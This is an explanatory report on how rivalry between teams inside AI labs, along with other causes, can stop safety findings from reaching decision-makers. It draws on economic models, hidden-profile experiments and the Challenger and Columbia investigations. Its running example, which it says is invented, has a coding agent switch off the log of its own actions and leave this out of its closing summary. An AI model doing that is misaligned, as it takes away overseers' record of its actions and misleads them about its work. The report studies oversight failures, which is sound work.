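# Internal competition between teams inside AI labs and its effect on safety information flow

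## How safety information travels inside an AI lab

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains large AI models and offers them to customers. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs divide their work among groups with separate tasks, managers and budgets, and these groups compete. Internal competition is rivalry between groups in one company, or under one owner, for resources, credit or control of decisions. It matters for safety because different groups learn different things about a model's dangers, and the people who run a test rarely set the launch date. Safety information, meaning any finding, warning or doubt about harm a model may cause or has caused, usually has to pass from one group to another before anyone can act on it. How much rivalry obstructs this is an open question, partly because information can fail to reach other groups for other reasons.

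### The groups and what they compete for

Research groups design and train the models. Their largest job is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Product teams turn models into services, and executives judge them mainly on launches and growth. Safety teams find, measure or reduce the risks of models. Security teams protect the company's systems and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Policy and legal staff deal with governments and advise on what the company must disclose. The chief executive and a few other leaders direct all these groups, and a board of directors oversees the leaders.

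The boundaries between teams inside a lab change over time. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. A month later, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's response that the team still existed. Outsiders cannot always establish which teams a lab has, and it is harder still for them to learn what information passes between those teams.

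Compute, the computing power that teams share for training, testing and running models, is the best-documented resource they compete over. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of it. OpenAI had to divide the rest among its other research and development work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Tae Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's most intense internal conversations are about this allocation. Fortune (2026) reported that chips are scarce even for research teams at Nvidia, which sells them.

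Current and former Google employees told Bloomberg that the company's researchers compete with its search and cloud businesses for chips (*Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, The Star, 2026). Andrew Dai, a former researcher, said a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. He said those who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for giving compute to the most important priorities.

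Safety work draws on the same pool of compute. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had earlier set up the Superalignment team to study how to control AI far more capable than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got this share and received far less through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

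Groups also compete for people and credit. Anna Goldie, who left Google DeepMind to found a company, told Bloomberg that Google had offered her more compute to stay. Tom McGrath, another former researcher, described promotion and "the glory of the big training run" as rewards for joining the main project. Launch dates are also at stake. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

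These accounts leave little doubt that groups compete. Several of the people who spoke about Google had left to found start-ups, so they have some reason to stress how hard it was to get compute there. None of the accounts describes a safety finding that one group kept from another.

### The path of one finding

Suppose that two weeks before a launch, a tester on the safety team runs 200 trials of the new model as a coding agent, a program that writes and executes code by itself. In six trials, the model switches off the log that records its actions and doesn't mention this in its closing summary. The example is invented, but the path the finding takes below follows published company rules where they exist.

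Who hears about a test result depends largely on what the test was for. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of evaluation at Google DeepMind. Model builders run "development evaluations" regularly to improve the model. "Assurance evaluations" come before a release decision and use prompts the builders have not seen, because a team that trains against a known test can raise the score without removing the problem. If the 200 trials were a development evaluation, the builders would see the result first and might fix the six cases without anyone else hearing about them.

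The tester takes the result to the team lead, who has to judge whether it is real. Six in 200 is 3%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4% (a 95% confidence interval). More trials would narrow the range, but they take compute and time, and both are short two weeks before a launch.

The next step is the release gate, a review that a model must pass before the company uses or sells it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, staff compile one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, including the remaining risk and notable limitations of the evidence. An internal panel of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, can then recommend launch, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient. The switched-off log would not automatically count in this review, because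 OpenAI treats undermining safeguards as a "research category". The safeguards report must account for it only if the model also reaches a High or Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may reject the panel's advice or decide without it. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision, but directors need some hint of the problem to know what to ask for. For major launches, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where needed to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI has been rewriting these rules since August 2026, so the details may change.

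Safety information can also travel outside the usual channels. Under a separate policy, any OpenAI employee may escalate a suspected breach of the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which means taking it to someone with the authority to act on it. If a problem appears only after launch, the framework provides for a response team to investigate and for the company to determine whether the law requires it to notify the authorities.

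Other companies have written down less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored published safety rules, found that reporting to senior management and boards ranged from structured reports to no formal mechanism. Amazon's testers must tell senior leaders of any evaluation that exceeds a critical threshold. A worrying result below the threshold, like the six trials here, is not guaranteed to reach them.

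### Four points of failure

First, nobody may run the test. Without compute for the 200 trials, or without any test for coding agents, there is no finding to pass on. Such gaps are common in a young field. Weidinger and colleagues noted that many existing safety tests covered only text at a time when developers were building models that also handle images, audio and video. Gaps can also arise when companies use their own models internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that developers put their most advanced systems to work inside the company first, and found no public evidence either way on how carefully companies check them there. OpenAI has since addressed this stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company went further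 and called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward. A missing test is the hardest failure to prove afterwards because it leaves almost no trace.

A safety team may also have a finding that doesn't reach the product team. For example, a tester posts the results of six trials in the safety team's own channel, the team's lead decides to wait for a second batch of trials, and the product team keeps preparing the launch.

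Softening is subtler. The tester's note reports six cases in 200, describes the disabled log and mentions the model's misleading summaries. The lead's memo refers to rare anomalies in an artificial setting. The chief executive's slide reads "no blocking issues". Each writer may sincerely believe their own version, since the interval from 1.4% to 6.4% can support either a calm or an alarmed reading. Every summary leaves something out, but it softens the finding when the missing information could have changed the decision. Here, both the number of cases and the fact that the model left things out of its own summaries could have done so.

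Finally, the finding may arrive intact and be overruled. The chief executive reads the tester's note, decides that extra monitoring will contain the risk, and launches. That may be a grave mistake, but the failure is in the decision, not the flow of information. Better channels would not have prevented it, though a different decision-maker or a stricter standard might have. If the chief executive launches without having read the note, however, the information did not arrive, whatever the rules permit. Overruling can also reduce later reporting, because testers who have watched leaders launch despite several findings may stop writing them up.

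### Five causes of silence

Internal competition is only one of five causes that can stop a safety finding from being passed on, and the other four can arise even in a company whose teams get on well.

Competition between companies affects every team in a lab. It shortens the time for tests and gives the lab more to lose from delay, even where product and safety teams want the same thing. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. Robinson's complaint about the sprint from launch to launch is at least as consistent with competition between companies as with conflict between teams.

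Fear of superiors can stop safety information from moving up the hierarchy. A tester who expects a bad review or dismissal may keep quiet in front of a manager on the same team. Ordinary division of labour can also block information, even when nobody has a bad motive, because specialists do not know what other specialists would find important. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this effect structural secrecy.

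Legal and security rules also affect how safety information travels. In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees for handling sensitive information outside its procedures, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had described them as safety and alignment researchers. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers cannot have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but objected that everything depended on what kind of information the three had handled, which the company had not made clear. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell a security breach from a warning sent outside the usual channels.

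In practice the causes mix. For example, the race between companies leads to an early launch date, which then turns the product team and the safety team into opponents. Still, each cause ought to leave a somewhat different pattern. Rival groups share information freely among their own members but withhold it from a group that could use it against them. Fear keeps people from reporting bad news to their superiors, even within one team. Division of labour causes even friendly groups to miss each other's findings, and harmless news gets lost as readily as alarming news. Secrecy restricts information according to how sensitive it is, usually under a written rule. The race reduces testing across the whole company, and testing should recover when the pressure from competitors eases.

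### When to blame rivalry

These patterns suggest three tests for any case in which someone blames internal competition for a silence:

1. The groups had opposed interests. One of them stood to lose compute, staff, a launch date, credit or control if the other learned of the finding.
2. The information existed and stopped between them. There is a dated note, message or test result on one side, and good reason to think that the other side did not receive it, or received only a weakened version.
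3. No other cause explains the stop as well.

The Superalignment case passes the first test but fails the second, because computing power, rather than a finding, failed to arrive. The tests are limited here, since rivalry can also prevent a finding from being made by denying resources to the people who would have looked for it. The evidence for that is in budgets rather than lost messages. The three dismissals at OpenAI fail the third test because, on the public facts, security rules explain them at least as well as rivalry does.

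Some kinds of evidence meet these tests better than others. Economic models can show when a self-interested group would withhold what it knows, but not how often labs meet those conditions. Experiments show whether people behave that way, usually for small stakes and among strangers. Official investigations in other industries come closest to meeting the second test, because investigators can obtain documents and question witnesses. However, most begin after disasters, so they rarely record rivalries that did no harm. Interview studies are good evidence of how safety staff understand their own position, but weak evidence of whether a particular message got through. Testimony from insiders includes names and dates, and often comes from people who lost the dispute they describe. Incident records can show both a warning and what the company did next, although the company usually chooses which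 incidents to publish. Comparing companies could in principle isolate the effect of rival groups, but there are only a handful of large labs, and they also differ in size, ownership and products.

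## What economic models and experiments say about sharing with internal rivals

Economists have two opposing accounts of how rivalry affects information sharing. In one, rivals expose what each would prefer to hide, which is the reasoning behind adversarial courts and a competitive press. In the other, people keep quiet because a rival could use what they say. Both can be correct, and the models are useful mainly for identifying the conditions under which each holds. Experiments show how people behave under some of those conditions.

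### Models in which rivals expose the facts

The classic argument for rivalry comes from persuasion games, models in which informed people try to sway a decision-maker by choosing which facts to show. They can withhold facts but cannot forge them. Suppose a product team wants to launch a model it has tested, and the chief executive knows the test took place. A team with a perfect result would show it, so the chief executive can treat silence as a sign of some flaw. A team with a small flaw therefore does better to reveal it than to let the chief executive imagine a larger one. In what economists call unravelling, the same reasoning then applies to each worse result in turn, until only a team with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by speaking.

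Unravelling requires a decision-maker who can draw the right conclusion from silence. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that rivalry can make up for the lack of this skill. If, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known and can prove it, the whole truth comes out. A product team would show every fact in favour of a launch and a safety team would show every fact against, so the chief executive would not need to infer anything from silence.

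This works when both sides are well informed and misreporting is prohibitively difficult or risky. Vaccari (2023) points out that misreporting is often feasible because others cannot fully verify what people say. An AI lab falls between these cases, since forging the logs of 200 trials would be difficult and dangerous, but describing six bad trials as "rare anomalies" is easy and nobody can prove the phrase false.

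A team may also be silent because it has nothing to report. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) follows earlier economists in assuming that a party sometimes has no information and cannot prove that it has none. This assumption stops the unravelling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a serious flaw, that teams run a thorough test on 60% of models, and that they show only clean results. Out of every 100 models, teams would then report nothing on 46, of which 40 were never tested and 6 failed the test. Ten of those 46 have the flaw, so a model with no reported result has a 22% chance of being flawed. If the chief executive knew that the model had been tested, silence would mean that it certainly had the flaw.

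Jansen and Pollak (2014) ran a laboratory experiment on markets with two competing firms, in which a firm sometimes received no information about demand, so a firm that stayed silent might have had nothing to disclose. Participants often disclosed selectively to influence their competitor, and they kept doing so when the experimenters changed the information structure or the type of competition. The stakes were commercial and the rivals were separate firms, but a team has the same opportunity to disclose selectively when its colleagues do not know which tests it has run.

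*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes a different case for rivalry, based on the effort of gathering facts. In its model, an employer cannot observe how hard an investigator searches and can make pay depend only on the final decision. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the employer undecided, as would one who had done no work, so the employer struggles to reward the search. Two advocates avoid this problem because each has a single cause and wins only by finding evidence for it. According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), the result is that opposed advocates either produce more information than one unbiased agent or leave the employer paying less for it.

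For an AI lab, the weak point is the assumption that both advocates have the means and the motive to search for evidence. Product teams have a clear reason to build the case for a launch, but a safety team needs an equally strong reason to build the case against it, and enough compute to do so. OpenAI's Superalignment team would have lacked the means, since by Fortune's account it never received the computing power it was promised. Paying safety staff for each launch they stop would give them a motive, but it would also give colleagues good reason to discount their warnings. The employer in the model also wants the right decision, whereas a chief executive under pressure from competitors may want the launch.

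### Who can reveal what

Gentzkow and Kamenica gave an example of rivalry reducing disclosure. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to publish information that every customer could use to learn whether its drug works for them.

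If both companies stay silent, the cautious customers buy nothing and the companies split the rest, so each sells to 25% of the market. If both publish, some of the cautious customers find a drug that works, and each company sells to 34%. Both companies would prefer this to mutual silence. But a company that publishes alone reveals to most customers that its drug will not work for them, so it sells to 20% of the market while its silent competitor sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximize their joint sales, both would publish.

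The outcome changes if each company can also publish facts about the other's drug. Each then gains by exposing its competitor, and full disclosure becomes a stable outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved more generally that competition between parties can leave the decision-maker with less information than collusion would, depending on what the parties want, unless each party could by itself make the outcome more informative in any way that all of them could together.

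Few AI labs are likely to meet that condition. A safety team can fail to meet it if it lacks the model, the logs or the compute to repeat a test. Two product teams competing for the same launch slot, each able to test only its own model, are in the same position as the two drug companies.

The theorem also leaves out features of ordinary office life. It assumes that producing information takes no effort. When it does take effort, each party may wait for another to do the work. The theorem also assumes that the parties act at the same time. When they take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking the other into revealing more, so two teams that know of flaws in each other's work could settle into a truce. It also assumes that nobody can drown out a finding with useless messages, but in a busy channel, other posts can bury a test result.

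### Models in which rivals bury the facts

In 1988 the economist Paul Milgrom described another way internal rivalry harms a firm. Employees who think they can sway a manager's decision will spend time and effort trying, even when the decision only moves money or status from one person to another. He called this influence activity. The firm loses the work they would otherwise have done, and the manager hears a slanted version of the facts. In 1992 Margaret Meyer, Milgrom and John Roberts extended the idea to units of a company. People in a unit with poor prospects have the most to fear from the next reallocation, so they have a strong reason to lobby.

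Compute budgets fit this description well. A quarterly reassessment like OpenAI's gives teams a regular reason to present their work favourably, and evidence that a team's model behaves dangerously is an argument for moving its chips elsewhere. Under Milgrom's remedies, a manager can discourage lobbying by fixing allocations in advance or refusing to hear appeals, but a chief executive who stops listening to teams' requests for resources may also miss their warnings.

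Kartik and colleagues asked how one party's disclosure changes when a second party also has information. If neither disclosing nor hiding has a cost, the second party makes no difference. If hiding has a cost, such as a legal penalty, the second party encourages the first to disclose. The first party will accept the cost of hiding a fact only if silence leaves the decision-maker with a more favourable view than the fact warrants. The second party's information will, on average, move that view closer to the truth, so the first party gains less by hiding. The paper's example of such a cost is the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

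When disclosing information takes more time or resources than staying silent, the effect reverses. A source will spend them only if silence would leave the decision-maker with too low an opinion of its case. A second source will often correct that opinion anyway, so the first has less reason to disclose. Kartik and colleagues found that a decision-maker can end up worse off with two sources than with one, even when the two have opposite biases. In a lab, two evaluation groups that each need a week of computing time to confirm a suspicious result might each leave the job to the other.

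A reviewer's independence can also stop making a difference. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, modelled a trader who proposes investments and a risk manager who approves or rejects them. Everyone sees the same evidence about which investment is likely to succeed. The trader shares in large gains but not in losses, and so leans towards the riskier investment even when the evidence favours the safer one. The risk manager gains less when a risky investment succeeds, so is harder to persuade. If rejection is likely enough, the trader proposes the investment that the evidence favours.

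The trader follows evidence that favours the safer investment when

p × A(safe) × g(safe) > (1 − p) × A(risky) × g(risky),

where p is the chance that the evidence is right, A is the chance of approval and g is the trader's reward if the investment succeeds. Suppose that the evidence is right 70% of the time and that the risk manager approves 70% of proposals that fit it and 30% of those that do not. The trader then follows the evidence as long as the reward for a risky success is less than about 5.4 times the reward for a safe one. If every proposal won approval, the limit would be about 2.3 times. The reviewer makes a large difference, but a sufficiently steep bonus overwhelms it. Weak evidence has a similar effect. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time and the approval rates are 60% and 40%, the limit with a reviewer drops to 2.25.

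For a product team choosing between launching now and launching after repairs, a large prize for being early is the equivalent of the steep bonus. Landier and colleagues also found that review becomes less effective when the reviewer shares in the gains, or when the trader can offer favours such as a promising career on the trading side. Safety staff who hold company shares or hope to move to a product team are in a comparable position. The paper's remedy is to increase the penalty for approving anything that goes against the evidence. With a high enough penalty the trader always complies, though the remedy is weaker when the evidence is poor. Everyone in this model can see the evidence, but the trader has a reason to disregard it.

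### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to combine the main forces. A team finds a flaw in its model shortly before launch. If it discloses the flaw, it loses 10 points from the delay. If it also has an internal rival, it loses another 4, because the rival will use the flaw to win some of the team's compute. If the team hides the flaw and someone finds out, it loses 40. The company's audit alone catches 20% of hidden flaws. A rival that can read the test logs raises the chance of discovery to 50%.

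| Situation | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of disclosing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 20% | 8 | 10 | Hide |
| Rival that cannot read the logs | 20% | 8 | 14 | Hide |
| Rival that can read the logs | 50% | 20 | 14 | Disclose |

Under the 20% audit, a rival that cannot read the logs does not change the team's decision. The team would have hidden the flaw anyway, though it now has a stronger reason to. If the chance of discovery rises to 30%, the expected loss from hiding is 12. A team without a rival would then disclose, since it would lose only 10 by doing so. With a rival that cannot read the logs, disclosing would mean a loss of 14, so the team would hide the flaw. Rivalry therefore discourages disclosure when the rival can only exploit what the team discloses, but encourages it if the rival can also uncover what the team hides.

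More generally, the team discloses when 40 times the chance of discovery exceeds the cost of disclosing, which happens when that chance is above 25% without a rival or above 35% with one. If the rival searches independently of the audit, it needs to catch only about 19% of the flaws that the audit misses to reach the 35% threshold. But access would not be enough if the compute at stake were worth more than 10, because disclosure would then cost more than 20 and the team would hide the flaw even from a rival with a 50% chance of exposing it.

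Giving rivals access to the logs can also discourage a team from running the test at all, a choice the example leaves out because it begins after the test. Suppose the team expects a 30% chance of finding a flaw. Without a rival, running the test carries an expected loss of 2.4, which is 30% of the 8 the team would lose by hiding the flaw. With a rival reading the logs, the expected loss is 4.2, or 30% of 14. Ignoring the benefits of finding the flaw, a team that can skip the test without penalty has nearly twice as much reason to do so. Opening the logs to rivals therefore works best when the company requires the test and someone outside the team can check that it was run.

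The example makes two favorable assumptions about the rival. It assumes that the rival reads the logs, although this takes time away from its own work, and that it reports accurately. A group that stands to gain compute from a flaw has an incentive to exaggerate one, so the decision-maker needs access to the same logs.

### How groups lose information without trying

The models assume that people withhold information deliberately. A long series of experiments, beginning with Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), shows that groups also lose information when nobody is deliberately withholding it. The experimenters asked 228 students at Miami University in Ohio to meet in groups of four and choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, while B and C had four each. Each candidate also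 had four bad qualities.

In some groups, every member read all the information. Before discussion, 67% of these students preferred A, and 83% of the groups chose A. In the other groups, the experimenters gave each member only two of A's eight good qualities but all four of its bad ones. Together the members still had all the information, and the experimenters warned them that others in the group might have different facts. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by combining what each of them knows.

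Discussion often made matters worse. When the facts given to students favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Students came away remembering more of the winner's strengths, which most of them had already known, but no more of the winner's weaknesses.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance, because it goes unmentioned only if all four leave it out. Stasser and Titus argued that preferences also contribute, since people tend to recall and mention whatever supports the option they already favour.

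They also expected that disagreement would draw out more facts, so in one version of the experiment they split the initial support between B and C. This did not help. Of these groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups where most members had started out favouring B, and the difference was not statistically significant. The seven groups that did choose A all happened to include at least two people who had favoured it from the start. A lone safety reviewer who brings an unwelcome fact to a launch meeting may therefore benefit more from having an ally than from a lively debate.

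Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to choose which of two professors should get a teaching award, and again found that discussion favoured facts all three members already knew. The quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. Groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the information.

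These results support structural secrecy as an explanation for many missing warnings. Groups of students with a common task and no budget to defend still lose most of the information they need, so even a large loss is weak evidence of rivalry. However, the students may not have been purely cooperative, since people in a discussion often want to look clever or win the argument. The classic experiments did not measure such motives.

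### What happens when the group competes

Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, varied the motive directly. In their first experiment, 90 psychology students at a French university worked in 30 groups of three to identify which of four suspects had caused a road accident. Of the 28 clues, every member received the same 19 background clues, and the nine that would identify the culprit were split evenly among the three members. The sheets showed which clues were shared and which only one member had, so members could knowingly withhold clues.

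Half the groups were told to find the best answer together. In the other half, each member was told to outperform the others by offering the best solution first. There was no prize. Clues held by only one member made up 65% of the information mentioned in the cooperative groups and 38% in the competitive groups. Sharing of the common clues did not differ significantly between the two.

All three members named the right culprit in 93% of the cooperative groups but only 33% of the competitive ones. A second experiment with 84 students from various subjects gave similar figures, 85% and 22%. Competing students were more suspicious of one another, and the more suspicious groups revealed fewer of the clues that only one member had. This mistrust statistically accounted for much of the difference in sharing between cooperative and competitive groups.

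The competitive groups also made less use of what they heard. Toma and Butera counted how often a member ruled out someone's first suspect, for example by pointing out that the guilty person was a man. Cooperative groups did this 4.2 times on average and competitive groups 1.6 times. When the researchers analyzed this count together with the amount of unshared information, the count predicted success and the amount of unshared information no longer did so significantly. This suggests that sharing a finding is not enough if nobody changes their mind because of it. But the analysis covered only 30 groups, and sharing is hard to separate from changing one's mind, because a member usually ruled out a suspect by revealing a clue.

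Time pressure is a more serious problem. A race to answer first encourages people to stop talking, and in the first experiment the competitive groups talked for 131 seconds on average, compared with 216 seconds for the cooperative groups. Toma and Butera replied that the cooperative groups first announced an answer just as quickly, after 131 seconds. But those groups then had another minute and a half to share clues and correct mistakes, so some of the harm may have come from haste rather than rivalry.

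The competing students shared what everyone already knew as readily as the cooperating students did, but held back information that gave them an advantage. Haste alone would be expected to reduce sharing of both kinds. An investigator looking for rivalry in a lab's records could check whether two teams exchange routine updates freely but don't share important test results. Unlike the groups in most earlier studies, the cooperative groups concentrated on clues that only one member had, probably because the sheets identified those clues. A tester who knows that no other team has run a particular test may similarly be more inclined to speak up about it.

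A 2015 review, *Cooperation versus competition effects on information sharing and use in group decision*, concluded that group members rarely cooperate and often withhold information that only they have. Much of the evidence on competition comes from a small group of researchers using similar puzzles, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

### Refusing a rival's knowledge

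Rivalry also affects how people receive information. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) compared reactions to good ideas from rivals inside and outside a person's own company. The more threatening people found an internal rival, the more they avoided that rival's knowledge. With external rivals, greater threat made people more eager to learn. People expected to lose more status by using a colleague's idea than by using an outsider's.

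Chicago Booth's *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* describes surveys of MBA students, who wrote about their own experiences of rivalry, rated their reactions to scenarios and said how much time and money they would spend on learning from a rival. In the last survey, some students first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves. This made them less defensive about internal rivals' ideas and less interested in ideas from outside, which suggests that a threat to self-esteem was at least part of the cause of the defensiveness. However, what people say in a survey that they would spend is an imperfect guide to how they behave at work.

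Earlier research on working managers had similar results. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) used two case studies and a survey to show that managers often valued knowledge from outsiders more than knowledge from their own colleagues.

If the effect extends to safety information, a product team might dismiss a finding from its own company's safety team but accept the same finding from an outside tester. That would be a reason to use external testers even when the internal team is equally competent. But these studies concerned useful ideas, and adopting a colleague's idea can hurt a manager's pride. A safety warning is different because accepting it can delay a team's launch, no matter who found the problem. The status effect probably matters most for test methods, because using a rival group's method means admitting that it was better.

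Wenpin Tsai (2002) examined knowledge sharing between the business units of one large company in *Social Structure of "Coopetition" Within a Multiunit Organization*. Units under tighter central control shared less. Units with more informal contact shared more when they competed for customers, but not when they competed for the company's internal resources. Teams in AI labs that compete for compute resemble units competing for internal resources, so encouraging safety and product staff to get to know each other may do less good there than managers hope. However, the study covered only one company and measured associations, so contact may have led to sharing, or units that already shared may have had more reason to meet.

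### From students to AI researchers

The simplest hidden-profile result is probably the safest to apply to an AI lab. It does not depend on anyone's motives, and a lab with hundreds of specialists divides its information far more finely than a group of four students. Labs have written records and formal reviews that the students lacked, and these can help recover scattered facts, but only if someone writes down the right fact and someone else knows to look for it.

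The effect of competition is harder to apply to AI labs. In the French experiments, strangers worked together for a few minutes with no prize at stake. AI researchers may work alongside the same people for years, so hiding a result can damage a reputation or a friendship. The rewards for hiding one can also be far larger. These differences have opposite effects on disclosure, and the experiments don't show which is stronger. Many people also join safety teams because they worry about the technology. Concealing a result is personally harder for them, which would raise the 40 in the worked example and make disclosure more likely.

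The tasks also differ. The accident had one culprit, and the students could see that their private clues mattered. A result like six bad trials in 200 is more ambiguous, so rivalry might influence judgments that seem honest as well as lead to deliberate concealment. A more realistic experiment would give working engineers an ambiguous test result, a launch date and a budget to defend, and would vary whether a competing team could read the logs.

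## Investigations of NASA, General Motors and the CIA and FBI

Official investigations follow real organizations over years, which the experiments could not do. Unusually detailed records exist on the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, a defective ignition switch at General Motors (GM), and two September 11 hijackers whom the CIA had identified long before the FBI knew to look for them. In each case, one group had information that another needed. The three tests for blaming rivalry apply to each case. They are whether the groups had opposed interests, whether the information stopped between them, and whether no other explanation fits as well.

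### Challenger

In the hours before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, warned that cold weather endangered the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints (Hond, 2025, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers and approved the launch. The senior officials who gave the final approval had not heard about the argument. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

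The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticized Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. Diane Vaughan began by looking for rule-breaking and chose the three most controversial decisions for close study. She wrote that the apparent violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Her explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) rests on normalization of deviance and structural secrecy.

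Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to treat an anomaly as normal. The shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to suffer any damage. When a flight came back with damaged O-rings, engineers worked out a cause, made a repair such as adding heat-resistant putty, and formally accepted the remaining risk. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment and made later damage look less alarming. Nobody had to decide to be reckless, because each step was small and had an engineering analysis behind it.

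The ordinary division of labor at NASA hid information, an effect called structural secrecy. Specialists could not check each other's work in detail, so they relied on each other's conclusions. Each level of review received a shorter summary than the level below it, and doubts were often cut first. The result resembles the hidden-profile experiments, except that NASA's formal paperwork gave people good reason to think they had seen everything important.

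Rivalry could have played a part. Marshall competed with NASA's other centers for money and reputation, so its managers had a motive to keep a fault quiet, and they did not pass the warning on. But Vaughan's explanation accounts for their silence at least as well. NASA's rules did not require the managers to report a dispute that they believed they had settled at their own level. Competition could still have had an indirect effect, because Vaughan also described a "culture of production" in which staff took tight budgets and schedules for granted. Pressure for resources could therefore shape which risks they accepted without anyone choosing to hide one.

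### Columbia

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing 81.7 seconds after launch in January 2003 and made a hole in it. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot air came in through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

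During the flight, engineers tried three times to get military images of the wing. Managers refused the requests, partly because nobody could identify a formal requirement for the images. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an angry email about the refusals but never sent it. He later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The engineers' analysis also became weaker as it was passed up to managers. One slide had a heading that test data indicated "conservatism", but a line near the bottom gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests.

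The board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board listed schedule pressure among the organizational causes. NASA had committed to finishing the core of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank in October 2002, and managers allowed the next two flights before anyone had resolved the problem.

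The shuttle program also paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it, and the safety staff could do little analysis of their own. In Landier and colleagues' model, this kind of dependence weakens review. Columbia is therefore a poor example of harmful rivalry. The safety office depended too much on the program to act as a rival, and a stronger internal opponent might have obtained the images. Hierarchy also explains Rocha's silence better than competition does.

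The board's agreement with Vaughan is less independent than it looks, because she largely wrote its chapter comparing the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out. But the board also drew on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded from outside the shuttle program, to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. It also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have direct authority over shuttle safety staff. NASA set up a separate engineering and safety center in 2003 and later gave engineers outside the program formal authority over technical standards.

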